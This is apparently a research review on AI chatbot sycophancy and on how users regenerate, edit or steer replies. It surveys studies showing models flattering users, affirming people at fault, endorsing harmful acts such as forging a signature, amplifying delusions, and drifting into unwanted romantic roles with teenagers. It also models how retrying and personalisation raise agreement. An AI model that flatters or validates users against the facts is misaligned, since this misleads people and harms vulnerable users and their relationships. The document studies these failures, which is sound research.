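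### Who would choose the remedy

All of these methods require the user to suspect a problem and want it fixed. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often deliberately seek affirming replies as emotional support. The researchers therefore argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their finding also weakens the case for relying on user instructions, because the people who most want affirmation have the least reason to ask for bluntness, even though some of them may need it.

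People with delusions are even less likely to ask for a more sceptical chatbot. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes research on 19 real conversations in which chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs. "People are really believing the AI," says Jared Moore, the study's first author. Somebody who thinks the chatbot has revealed an important truth will see no need for a setting that makes it question their beliefs.

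Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects users. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* describes a mathematical simulation by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington. Some of the simulated users knew that chatbots flatter people and allowed for it when updating their beliefs. They were less likely to become certain of something false, but the risk remained because they couldn't always tell a flattering reply from an impartial one. The simulated users were idealised reasoners, so the result doesn't estimate how often real people are misled. The article also mentions a real user, Eugene Torres, an accountant who recognised that his chatbot was flattering him and still fell under its influence.

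A company's change to the model itself reaches people who would never look for a setting. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, OpenAI says sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in GPT-5. If the company's own figure is roughly right, users got the improvement without doing anything.

Independent research also suggests that the choice of model matters. Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds* describes a test of five models with a simulated user who gradually came to believe the world was a computer simulation. The researchers rated GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro Preview as high-risk. Luke Nicholls, who led the study, calls reinforcing such beliefs "a preventable alignment failure", meaning that developers could design models to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues similarly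 want to address the incentives that produce sycophancy.

Users would still need output controls with a franker model, because it would still misread names, misunderstand stories and produce replies that people reasonably refuse. But they could also use those controls to get around its frankness. If the model gives much the same advice every time, regenerating won't be enough, and the woman would have to change her story or tell the chatbot to take her side.

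## What people regenerate, edit and reject answers for

Whether people use output controls to avoid frank advice depends on what they dislike about the replies they reject. Suppose the woman regenerates the reply that suggests an apology. She may be correcting an error, such as the wrong name for her sister. She may dislike the style, because the reply ran to six paragraphs when she wanted two lines. If she set up a companion to talk like a sarcastic old friend, she may want the character to be consistent and reject a reply that sounds like a counselling leaflet. Or she may have understood the reply and not wanted to hear that she was at fault. Critics of output controls worry mainly that people will reject unwelcome judgement, while defenders mostly have errors, style and consistency in mind.

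The software records the same click whatever the user's reason, and a user can have several reasons at once. If a reply gets her sister's name wrong and also blames her, she can sincerely say she regenerated it because of the name, even if the blame was also a reason.

### How often people use the controls

Chai, a companion app, logs each request for a new reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, define a "retry rate" for such logs:

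retry rate = replies regenerated at least once / all replies

If users regenerate 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 replies, the retry rate is 5%, whether they pressed the button once or ten times for each of the 50. The rate therefore doesn't measure what critics fear most, which is users pressing repeatedly until the chatbot takes their side.

The researchers worked with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. The data show whether the user asked for another reply, but not why. To train a system that predicts which replies people will find engaging, the researchers assumed that users were dissatisfied with every reply they regenerated and content with the rest. That is a sensible shortcut with so much data, but someone may regenerate a decent reply out of curiosity, or dislike a reply and argue with it instead. The team released the data, so other researchers could look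 for patterns in the rejected replies. However, those replies came from an entertainment app that ran on a small language model, which probably made more mistakes than current assistants do.

*When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) compares a chat assistant and a searchable gallery in the same creative AI product. Users reformulated their requests at a rate of 44.4% in the chat and 33.1% in the gallery. In the gallery, they searched again because the results were irrelevant. In the chat, they mostly wanted to change something the assistant had made, with requests such as "make it bluer". In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 74.8% of people who used chatbots at least weekly said they did not change the default tone settings. So people may often revise a piece of work while leaving the chatbot's general manner alone. Neither study's figures cover regenerating,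 though, and pressing a button takes less effort than finding a setting.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, asked people about regenerating directly. They studied close relationships with general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, using 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners, a survey and 13 interviews. The survey drew 502 responses, but many were spam or implausible, and the researchers kept 43. Respondents rated how often they used eight ways of steering a companion:

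- asking it in conversation to change its behaviour
- regenerating responses
- editing its memory
- deleting a conversation
- writing standing instructions
- changing the underlying model
- moving to another company's chatbot
- retraining a model on their own data

Standing instructions and requests made in conversation were among the more common methods, and people were more reluctant to alter memories and past conversations. The researchers do not discuss regenerating in their summary of these answers. A precise figure would be hard to generalise because there were only 43 respondents, all volunteers from companion communities. Even in a random sample of that size, if half said they regenerated often, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. The survey also asked how often people regenerated replies, but not what was wrong with them.

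### Errors and style

People who type a complaint usually give some idea of what they want changed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users shared their conversations in exchange for using GPT models for everyday tasks, while LMSYS users were mainly testing and comparing models.

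The researchers divided negative feedback into four types: rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying it was wrong and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something missing, such as a label on the y-axis of a graph. Feedback made up more than half of users' messages later in the conversations, and praise was rare. Refusals explained little of the dissatisfaction, since most people who pushed back had received an answer and found it inadequate. In larger samples, the chatbots refused in fewer than 3% of replies, and the rate was about the same whether users responded positively or negatively.

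This is good evidence that people are often dissatisfied with ordinary answers. It is weaker evidence about their motives, because the categories describe the form of a complaint. "That's wrong, she invited me" and "That's wrong, I didn't overreact" would presumably both count as corrections, but only the first corrects a plain fact. The researchers did not analyse emotional conversations separately. Someone who feels hurt and would rather not explain may prefer the regenerate button to typing a complaint.

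Evidence from companion apps links chatbot errors to the controls for regenerating, editing and rejecting answers. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,374 posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum, written between October 2022 and March 2025. They developed categories from a sample, then had a language model sort the full set. In 5,166 posts (23%), people wanted the chatbot to follow what had already happened in the conversation.

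Many of their complaints were about continuity errors. In one interrogation story, the chatbot remained suspicious after a DNA test had proved the user's character innocent. Another chatbot didn't recognise its own first name. One user's solution was "swiping right for new answers, deleting messages, or editing the word out". Another had to edit the chatbot's replies whenever it called them "she". These users wanted the chatbot to get things right rather than flatter them.

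Style is less well documented as a reason for changing or rejecting answers in conversation than in creative work, where a request for a bolder font is almost certainly about style. In personal conversations, objections to style can be hard to separate from objections to the judgement in the answer. Someone who calls a reply "cold" may mean that it was curt or that it didn't take her side.

### Keeping a character consistent

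Ma and colleagues report that 1,441 posts, or 17.23%, were about training a chatbot to portray a character. That percentage implies a total of about 8,360 posts, apparently those that the language model classified as relevant to the study's questions. The 1,441 posts are 6.44% of the full collection. They cover several methods, including writing a detailed description of the character, supplying sample dialogue, sending long replies to encourage long ones in return, and editing the chatbot's replies. The researchers give no separate count for editing, so the 17.23% should not be read as the share of users who edit replies.

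A user quoted in the study explains the purpose of editing: if you change a reply towards what you want, "the next generation should be closer in that direction." Users think of this as training the chatbot, although within a single chat the model only continues from the edited text. The technique works for any content, so a user could make a detective more cynical or a friend more approving. The posts in the study are mostly about the character.

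Some users wanted the chatbot to be less kind. One wrote a summary every four messages because the chatbot kept forgetting the plot, including that "you're not supposed to be nice to me". Another complained that a chatbot based on an established character openly called them attractive, which the original character probably wouldn't have done. In role-play, then, people don't always choose the warmest reply, and may reject a compliment because it spoils the story. This preference for convincing fiction may not carry over to conversations about real people.

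Unwanted affection can also be more serious. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had identified as probably written by teenagers. Some described companion chatbots drifting into romantic or sexual roles that the user did not want. A teenager who rejects such a reply is setting a boundary, and the chatbot's approval is part of why the reply is unwelcome.

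In long relationships with general-purpose chatbots, people often want to preserve a character they already know. About a third of the Reddit discussions Lee and colleagues studied were about changes to the models or ways of coping with them. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people felt that their companion had lost its humour or spontaneity. They kept documents about its personality and repeated familiar phrases to bring back its old manner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) also found that coping with model updates and loss was one of six main themes in 1,506 popular posts from the same forum. Both teams studied the same community, so their findings don't show how common the concern is elsewhere.

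Many people in these relationships were reluctant to steer their companions, and Lee and colleagues' respondents leaned against it overall. The researchers sorted respondents into three types by clustering, which groups people with similar answers. Those most open to steering did it directly, for example by asking for particular behaviour. A mixed group preferred indirect methods or moved the companion to another platform. The least open used few strategies. One woman in this group encouraged her companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control his behaviour. The researchers warn that the sample is small and that not everyone fits neatly into a group.

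This reluctance fits another difference the researchers found. Some people customised a companion by writing its traits into the instructions, while others preferred to "discover" it, letting a personality emerge over months of conversation. Someone who wants to discover a companion has a reason to leave its replies alone, because choosing them would make it harder to believe it has a mind of its own. But a companion might still come to resemble a user who never regenerates a reply, since the companions of people who used indirect guidance commonly mirrored their interests and behaviour.

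### Unwelcome judgement

None of these studies links regenerating a reply to disagreement in an emotional conversation, but none set out to test for that link, so its absence is weak evidence that people don't behave this way. Some users in the studies objected to what a chatbot said about them or about other people, and some welcomed being contradicted.

In *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), users of companion apps describe how they respond to biased or discriminatory remarks from their companions. Two participants stepped outside the role-play with a bracketed note asking the companion to stop. Another told the companion it shouldn't say such things, then scripted its reaction by adding in brackets that it looked confused and was beginning to realise its mistake. Objecting to a prejudiced remark is a good use of this technique, but it would also work to make a chatbot take back sound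 advice.

Lee and colleagues found that people set firmer boundaries when a companion chatbot behaved in unexpected or hurtful ways, especially after safety restrictions changed how it spoke to them. Users wrote new instructions or negotiated with it as they might with a person. One respondent felt that the chatbot had made fun of them for oversharing. This partly matches what critics describe, because people steered the chatbot after it hurt their feelings in an emotional relationship. But mockery and sudden coldness are different from fair criticism, and the researchers mention instructions and conversation here, not the regenerate button. They also cite earlier research in which people reworded requests or overlooked unwanted replies to preserve their idea of a companion, which suggests that people can avoid unwelcome answers without using any output control.

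In a more painful example from Ma and colleagues, a chatbot told a user who was playing out a story about a cheating partner that they "just weren't enough". The user started crying and connected the reaction to their own low self-esteem. The quoted passage doesn't mention the user swiping for a gentler reply, but if they had, it would be hard to call that avoiding useful criticism.

Other people valued disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' study, several described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship, and others said playful banter made the relationship feel comparable to one with a human. Companions that expressed different opinions seemed more capable of acting intentionally. The researchers conclude that people may find a companion more authentic when it disagrees with them. One respondent welcomed GPT-5 because their companion was "no longer mindlessly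 sycophantic". Noshin and colleagues found similar preferences among ChatGPT users, some of whom skipped flattering passages or switched to a competing chatbot. One was pleased when Grok called an offensive joke rude.

These accounts are evidence against the idea that people in emotional conversations want only praise, but they don't show that people accept criticism about things that matter to them. A user may enjoy a companion's strong opinions about films, or even its teasing, and still reject its opinion of how she treated her sister. She may also enjoy talking to a companion that seems to have its own views and still ignore its advice.

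Lee and colleagues came close to testing the critics' claim in their survey. They asked people who remembered a significant argument with their companion whether they had steered the companion more, less or about as much afterwards. They report that steering increased after harmful model updates and after people joined online communities, but they don't name arguments as another cause. This counts slightly against the critics, but the question combined all forms of steering, and a survey this small could easily miss an effect. If ten people had changed how much they steered after an argument, at least nine would have to report an increase for it to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided binomial test.

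People may also be more likely to remember the disagreements they kept. Users can look back on an argument with a companion chatbot as a milestone only if they left its objection in place long enough to answer it. Someone who regenerates a criticism within seconds and continues from a kinder reply has no argument to remember, and would probably report none in a survey.

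## Whether choosing among answers selects for agreement

Whether a user gets more agreement by regenerating an unwelcome reply depends on how much the model's answers to the question vary and which one the user keeps.

### What retrying does

Suppose each answer takes her side with probability p, independently of the others, and she stops at the first one that does. She fails only if every answer goes against her, so her chance of getting an approving answer within n tries is

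1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model takes a user's side in 30% of its answers (p = 0.3), the chance that at least one of four independent answers (n = 4) supports her is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. These numbers are illustrative.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that p is the same for every question. A model that always affirms the user on three questions in ten and never on the rest would also average 30%, but retrying would change nothing. If p were 0.1 for half the questions and 0.5 for the other half, four tries would produce at least one affirming answer 64% of the time. The table compares these cases, and its last column covers the opposite kind of user, who rejects flattery and stops at the first frank answer.

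| How the model's answers vary | Approving answer on one try | After up to four tries, wanting approval | After up to four tries, wanting frankness |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 for every question | 30% | 76% | 1% |
| p = 0.1 for half, 0.5 for half | 30% | 64% | 3% |
| Always approves on 30%, never on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The same button can therefore more than double the approval a user ends up with or almost eliminate it. For a given average, the effect is largest when p is the same for every question, so four tries can raise an average of 30% to at most 76%.

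### Best-of-n sampling

Developers use an automated version of this process called best-of-n sampling. The software draws n answers, scores each with a reward function and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the reward is 1 for taking the user's side and 0 for anything else, best-of-4 gives the same 76%.

Researchers measure how far selection moves the answers away from the model's own distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

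D = average of log(probability after selection / probability before selection)

The average is over the selected answers, and the logarithm is natural. D is 0 if selection changes nothing. Many papers gave its value for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound.

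Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which the reward function prefers. Best-of-n returns the preferred answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Selection can at most double that answer's probability, from 1/2 to 1, so the drift never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula's value keeps growing with n. In the woman's case, with p = 0.3 and four tries, the actual drift is about 0.45.

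The bound means a few clicks can't take a user far from what the model already tends to say. If only one answer in 100 would take the user's side, four tries give about a 4% chance of seeing one. Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer selected from n tries beats a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward, which is 80% for n = 4.

A user doesn't have to want agreement to select for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-n increases any behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-ranked answers. If g is 1 for an answer with the behaviour and 0 for one without it, and U is the share of the model's answers that rank no higher than this one, then

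change in the behaviour's rate = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose the woman picks the better written of two replies. If 30% of replies take her side, and those replies rank on average at the 60th percentile for style instead of the 50th, the covariance is 0.03. The share of approving replies she keeps then rises from 30% to 36%, although she was judging only the prose.

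### Which answers people choose

People choosing between chatbot answers seem to slightly prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly each answer validated the user's claims in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers to their own questions, the chosen answer was the more validating one in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. In HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices, the figures were 35.5% and 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, they were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%.

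Much of this preference was reasonable, because it often appeared where the user's claim was correct. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the cases closest to the woman's situation, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one.

These choices differ from pressing regenerate because the participants saw the answers side by side, often from different models, and the researchers did not specifically select people who were upset. Someone who has just read that she was wrong may have a stronger preference for agreement than a volunteer comparing two pieces of text.

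### How much confidence an approving answer justifies

Retrying can also mislead a user about how much support she has. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong to walk out. The model takes her side with probability 0.6 if she was right and 0.3 if she was wrong. By Bayes' rule, one approving answer on the first try justifies a confidence of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%

Now suppose she knows only that an approving answer turned up within four tries. That had a 97% chance of happening if she was right and a 76% chance if she was wrong, so it is weak evidence:

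0.974 / (0.974 + 0.760) = 56%

If she also remembers that the first three answers went against her, her confidence should be lower still:

(0.4³ × 0.6) / (0.4³ × 0.6 + 0.7³ × 0.3) = 27%

If she counts every answer, she should be less confident than before she asked. She would be wrong to treat the fourth reply as though it were the first and feel 67% sure. This mistake is easier to make when a product removes rejected answers from the screen.

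The size of the error again depends on how the answers vary. If the model always gives the same verdict on a given question, extra tries add no information, and an approving answer still justifies 67% confidence.

### How much repeated answers vary

In the most relevant tests, researchers ask a model the same moral question several times. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model chose one of five verdicts, such as that the writer, the other person or nobody was at fault.

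Over three runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time in 96.1% of the conflicts, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. Choosing among three answers could therefore have changed a user's share of approving verdicts by at most 3.9 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 13.4 with DeepSeek, since only the remaining conflicts offered more than one verdict. By comparison, three tries raise approval by 36 percentage points in the illustration with p = 0.3 for every question. However, the researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.4, and higher settings would probably produce more variation.

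Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers from recent models to each of 240 short moral scenarios. Even for the three models that users' opinions swayed most, all 21 answers agreed on 175 to 223 of the scenarios. But 21 matching answers are compatible with a 13% chance of the other verdict on each draw, which would give a user a 43% chance of seeing it within four tries.

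Other tests of fixed-choice answers mostly found similar stability. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), two Claude models repeated their answers to identical moral prompts 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested how eight models judge persuasive replies, running the test three times on each. For seven of them, at least 86% of pairs of runs agreed, but for MiniMax-M2.5 only about 71% did.

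High agreement between replies can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) had models play the targets of persuasion and drew three replies at each of 3,000 points in the conversations. Pairs of replies agreed 90% to 97% of the time on whether the character accepted the argument. But some models accepted only 2% to 3% of the time, and at a 3% acceptance rate, two unrelated replies would agree 94% of the time by chance.

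Answers vary more when models must make finer distinctions or can write freely. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations to rate healthcare decisions on five- or seven-point scales, ten times each. The most common rating came up in a median of 63% to 84% of trials, depending on the question. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (2025), which used older models, classified the positions models took in three free-text answers to each scenario about subtle sexism. GPT-4's three answers took the same position in only 58% of scenarios.

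Free-text answers are closer to what a chatbot user sees, so the verdict studies probably understate how much choice she has. Two replies can both advise an apology while one calls her behaviour childish and the other calls it understandable. If she mainly wants a kinder tone, retrying may get her one even if the verdict stays the same.

The amount of variation also depends on the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI models repeatedly chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. They never changed their choice on many questions but chose almost at random on others. This resembles the lower rows of the table more than the top one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that the models' verdicts varied most on ambiguous conflicts.

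Retrying is therefore likely to have the most effect in disputes where blame is debatable. A kinder second answer may be reasonable there, but it is based on no more information than the first. If the model's answers consistently fault the user, retrying will usually produce the same judgement. Retrying also won't help a user who wants the truth if every answer to her question is flattering.

### Whether the model and its context matter more

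A sceptic could argue that the buttons matter less than this suggests, because they only select from answers the model was already likely to give. Models do differ widely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. With no added context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Even if each try were independent, the assumption that makes retrying most effective, a user who tried four times would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least one such answer from the best model, compared with 93% from the worst.

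Companies' own reports for newer models are less informative. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but users can't learn from that comparison how often the model still flatters people.

A model's context also affects its answers. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025) recruited 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for their everyday questions over two weeks. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the whole conversation stayed in the context. The researchers then chose ten Reddit conflicts in which the community had blamed the poster and rewrote them as situations any student might describe, each ending with a question such as whether the user had been wrong.

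Five models answered these questions with no context, with a student's conversation history, and with a memory profile summarising that student. Another language model counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Its judgements matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, after adding each kind of context.

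| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

A short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation on three of the models. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Unrelated conversations of similar length also made some models more agreeable, raising Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the longer contexts and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

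The same study tested whether models adopt a user's political perspective. Students rated how closely the models' explanations of ten policy topics matched their views. Giving the models the students' conversations made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched more closely when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that if you rely on a model over a long period, you "may find yourself in an echo chamber that you can't escape." His study measured the models' answers but did not follow changes in the students' opinions.

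Bhattacharjee and colleagues found smaller effects with more models and many more questions. They placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and coding slightly reduced agreement, which counts against the idea that length alone makes models agreeable. Personal conversations without a profile raised agreement by about two points.

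So personalisation can have a large effect on some models, but its average effect in this larger test is about the same size as the variation between repeated verdicts. The sceptic's case is stronger for the choice of model than for memory. Personalisation can also add to the effect of repeated tries. If a profile raises p, the chance of an approving answer on each try, from 0.30 to 0.37, the chance of getting at least one in four tries rises from 76% to as much as 84%.

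### Rewording the question

The way a user asks can change an answer more than regenerating it. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the conflicts in their study from another point of view, or without the forum's usual wording, 24.3% of verdicts changed even though the events stayed the same. Different instructions also had large effects. When they sent only the story, without asking for a verdict, the share of replies that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice instead. In an ordinary chat, the first answer may therefore already be gentle enough that the user has little reason to regenerate it.

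However, slanting a message doesn't reliably work. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to a story made the models slightly more likely to blame the writer. Saying that the other person had behaved this way before shifted the blame most effectively. If the woman edits her message, accusing her sister of something new will probably help her more than declaring her own innocence.

*SyPS* (2026) compared neutral wording with requests that sought validation or discouraged sycophancy. On conflicts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, several models affirmed the writer more when the request sought validation or applied emotional pressure. On open-ended questions, the models often affirmed users under most wordings.

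Stating an opinion can change a model's answer even when retrying would not. In one of Huang and Zhang's scenarios, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 sampled answers, but switched to calling it wrong after the user expressed fairly confident disagreement. Across all 240 scenarios, the same statement of disagreement raised Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 percentage points, compared with asking again without it. GPT-5 Mini's rate rose by 38.1 points, while Claude Opus 5's did not change.

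The pattern was different when the user disputed an answer without giving an opinion. GPT-5 Mini's rate rose by only 4.7 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose by 21.7. For some models, typing an objection changes the answer far more than pressing regenerate does, and the effect depends on the content of the objection.

### How a kept or edited reply affects later answers

A reply that the woman keeps or edits stays in the context, so it can pull the next answer towards the same position.

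Huang and Zhang tested this by replacing a model's answer with text supporting one verdict or the other, then asking the model to answer again. They compared the result with what would happen if the model ignored the inserted text. For example, a model that normally reaches a certain verdict 80% of the time would still reach it 80% of the time after the opposite verdict was inserted.

In the tests, after an inserted bare verdict for the less common side, models returned to their usual view only 0.53 times as often as they would have without it. With a written rationale, the figure was between 0.37 and 0.40. In the example, the 80% would fall to about 42% after the bare verdict and to about 30% after the rationale. The models' own less common answers had about the same effect as an inserted rationale, so a rare approving reply that the woman found by retrying could steer the conversation about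 as much as one she wrote herself.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) offers indirect support. A single wrong answer placed in the context swayed the model 91.6% of the time when it had no named speaker, compared with 51.3% when it had one. But those answers were not in the model's own turn, so the figures don't measure the effect of editing a reply.

The influence of a kept reply also depends on what the user writes next. When Huang and Zhang followed one of a model's less common answers with a fairly confident opposing opinion, nine of ten models became 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more likely to return to their usual verdict. Most other follow-up lines had a similar effect, but a line agreeing with the answer made eight of the ten models less likely to abandon it. If the woman asks whether her approving reply is really fair, the chatbot may well go back to advising her to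 apologise. If she writes that she is glad someone finally understands, it is more likely to keep siding with her.

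## Whether validating answers strengthen beliefs in emotional conversations

Suppose the woman now has a reply that takes her side, either because she regenerated the first one or because the model gave it straight away. She might feel better and ring her sister anyway. Or she might become surer that she was right to walk out, and wait for her sister to apologise. To find out which is more likely, researchers give people chatbots that agree or disagree with them and compare their beliefs afterwards. In most of these experiments the researchers chose which kind of answer each person got, so the results don't show how often people would have picked an approving one.

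### Advice about personal conflicts

The experiments closest to her situation appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models. On posts where Reddit users had blamed the writer, the models affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time on average. Counting only replies that took a clear position, the models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, which included a plan to copy a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

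The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults. In the first two, each participant imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had modified the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the user's actions, and they checked that the agreeable version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial products do.

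Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares the ratings of people who got approval with those of people who got criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
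| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, eight-round chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

All six differences were statistically significant. The type of reply also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

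The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives. Judging from the percentages, people who got approval felt about equally right in the first and third experiments, averaging 5.3 and 5.2. Those who got criticism averaged 3.3 for the imagined conflict and 4.2 for the real one. People may be harder to persuade that they were wrong in a real conflict. But they may also have been less at fault in the conflicts they recalled, since the imagined ones came from posts where the community had blamed the writer. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, according to an earlier version of the paper.

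The main weakness is that every participant received advice, so the gap between the groups could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say that people often took their attempts at neutral replies as approval.

This matters less for the effects of regenerating answers than for whether chatbots do harm overall. A user who replaces a critical reply with an approving one moves from one of the experiment's two conditions to the other. However, the user has read both replies, while each participant read only one kind. The criticism might weaken the effect of the approval, or the user might dismiss the criticism more easily after seeing the chatbot give the opposite view.

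Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return to that source with a similar question. They also had more trust in its competence and integrity. The researchers asked about returning after only one encounter and didn't check whether anyone came back.

People trusted an adviser less when told it was an AI rather than a human, but its approval changed their judgement by about as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Many participants called the agreeable chatbot "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Someone in a quarrel probably gives more weight to approval from an apparently neutral outsider than to approval from a loyal friend.

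An exploratory analysis found that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which could be one way this happens. If the chatbot's answer is entirely about the woman's hurt feelings, she has less reason to wonder how her sister felt when she left.

### How an ordinary chatbot compares

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to agree or disagree. Hall and Hart (2026) ran an experiment with 438 people to test which of them an ordinary product resembles. Lee (2026) describes it in the Korean essay *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose agreeable AI"). Each participant chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its usual behaviour.

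People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart treat as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had similar results to the validating one, both in how much people enjoyed it and in how hard they seemed to think.

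This suggests that many users get the validating experience without using any output control. But the outcomes in Lee's account are enjoyment, perceived learning and effort, not how sure people were of their position before and after the chat, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether validation strengthens beliefs. Someone can write at length because she is thinking harder or because she is defending herself against a chatbot that keeps objecting. The experiment also covered only one conversation, and Lee does not say how the researchers allocated people to the three chatbots.

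Some people do act on what chatbots tell them. Lee cites a South Korean government survey that included 449 people who had recently used generative AI for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of them said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey didn't record whether the advice agreed with what they already wanted to do.

### Agreement about politics

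In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. The last one tested pleasant validation separately from one-sided information, which the other studies had combined. The experiments were about political disagreements, so the results apply to emotional conversations only by analogy, although people can be emotional about politics too.

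Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that 1,083 Americans talked with a version of GPT-4o in the first experiment. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their position, some with one that questioned it, and some with one that had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. The researchers measured people's views and their certainty before and after the chat. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers assigned participants to groups at random after taking the first measurements.

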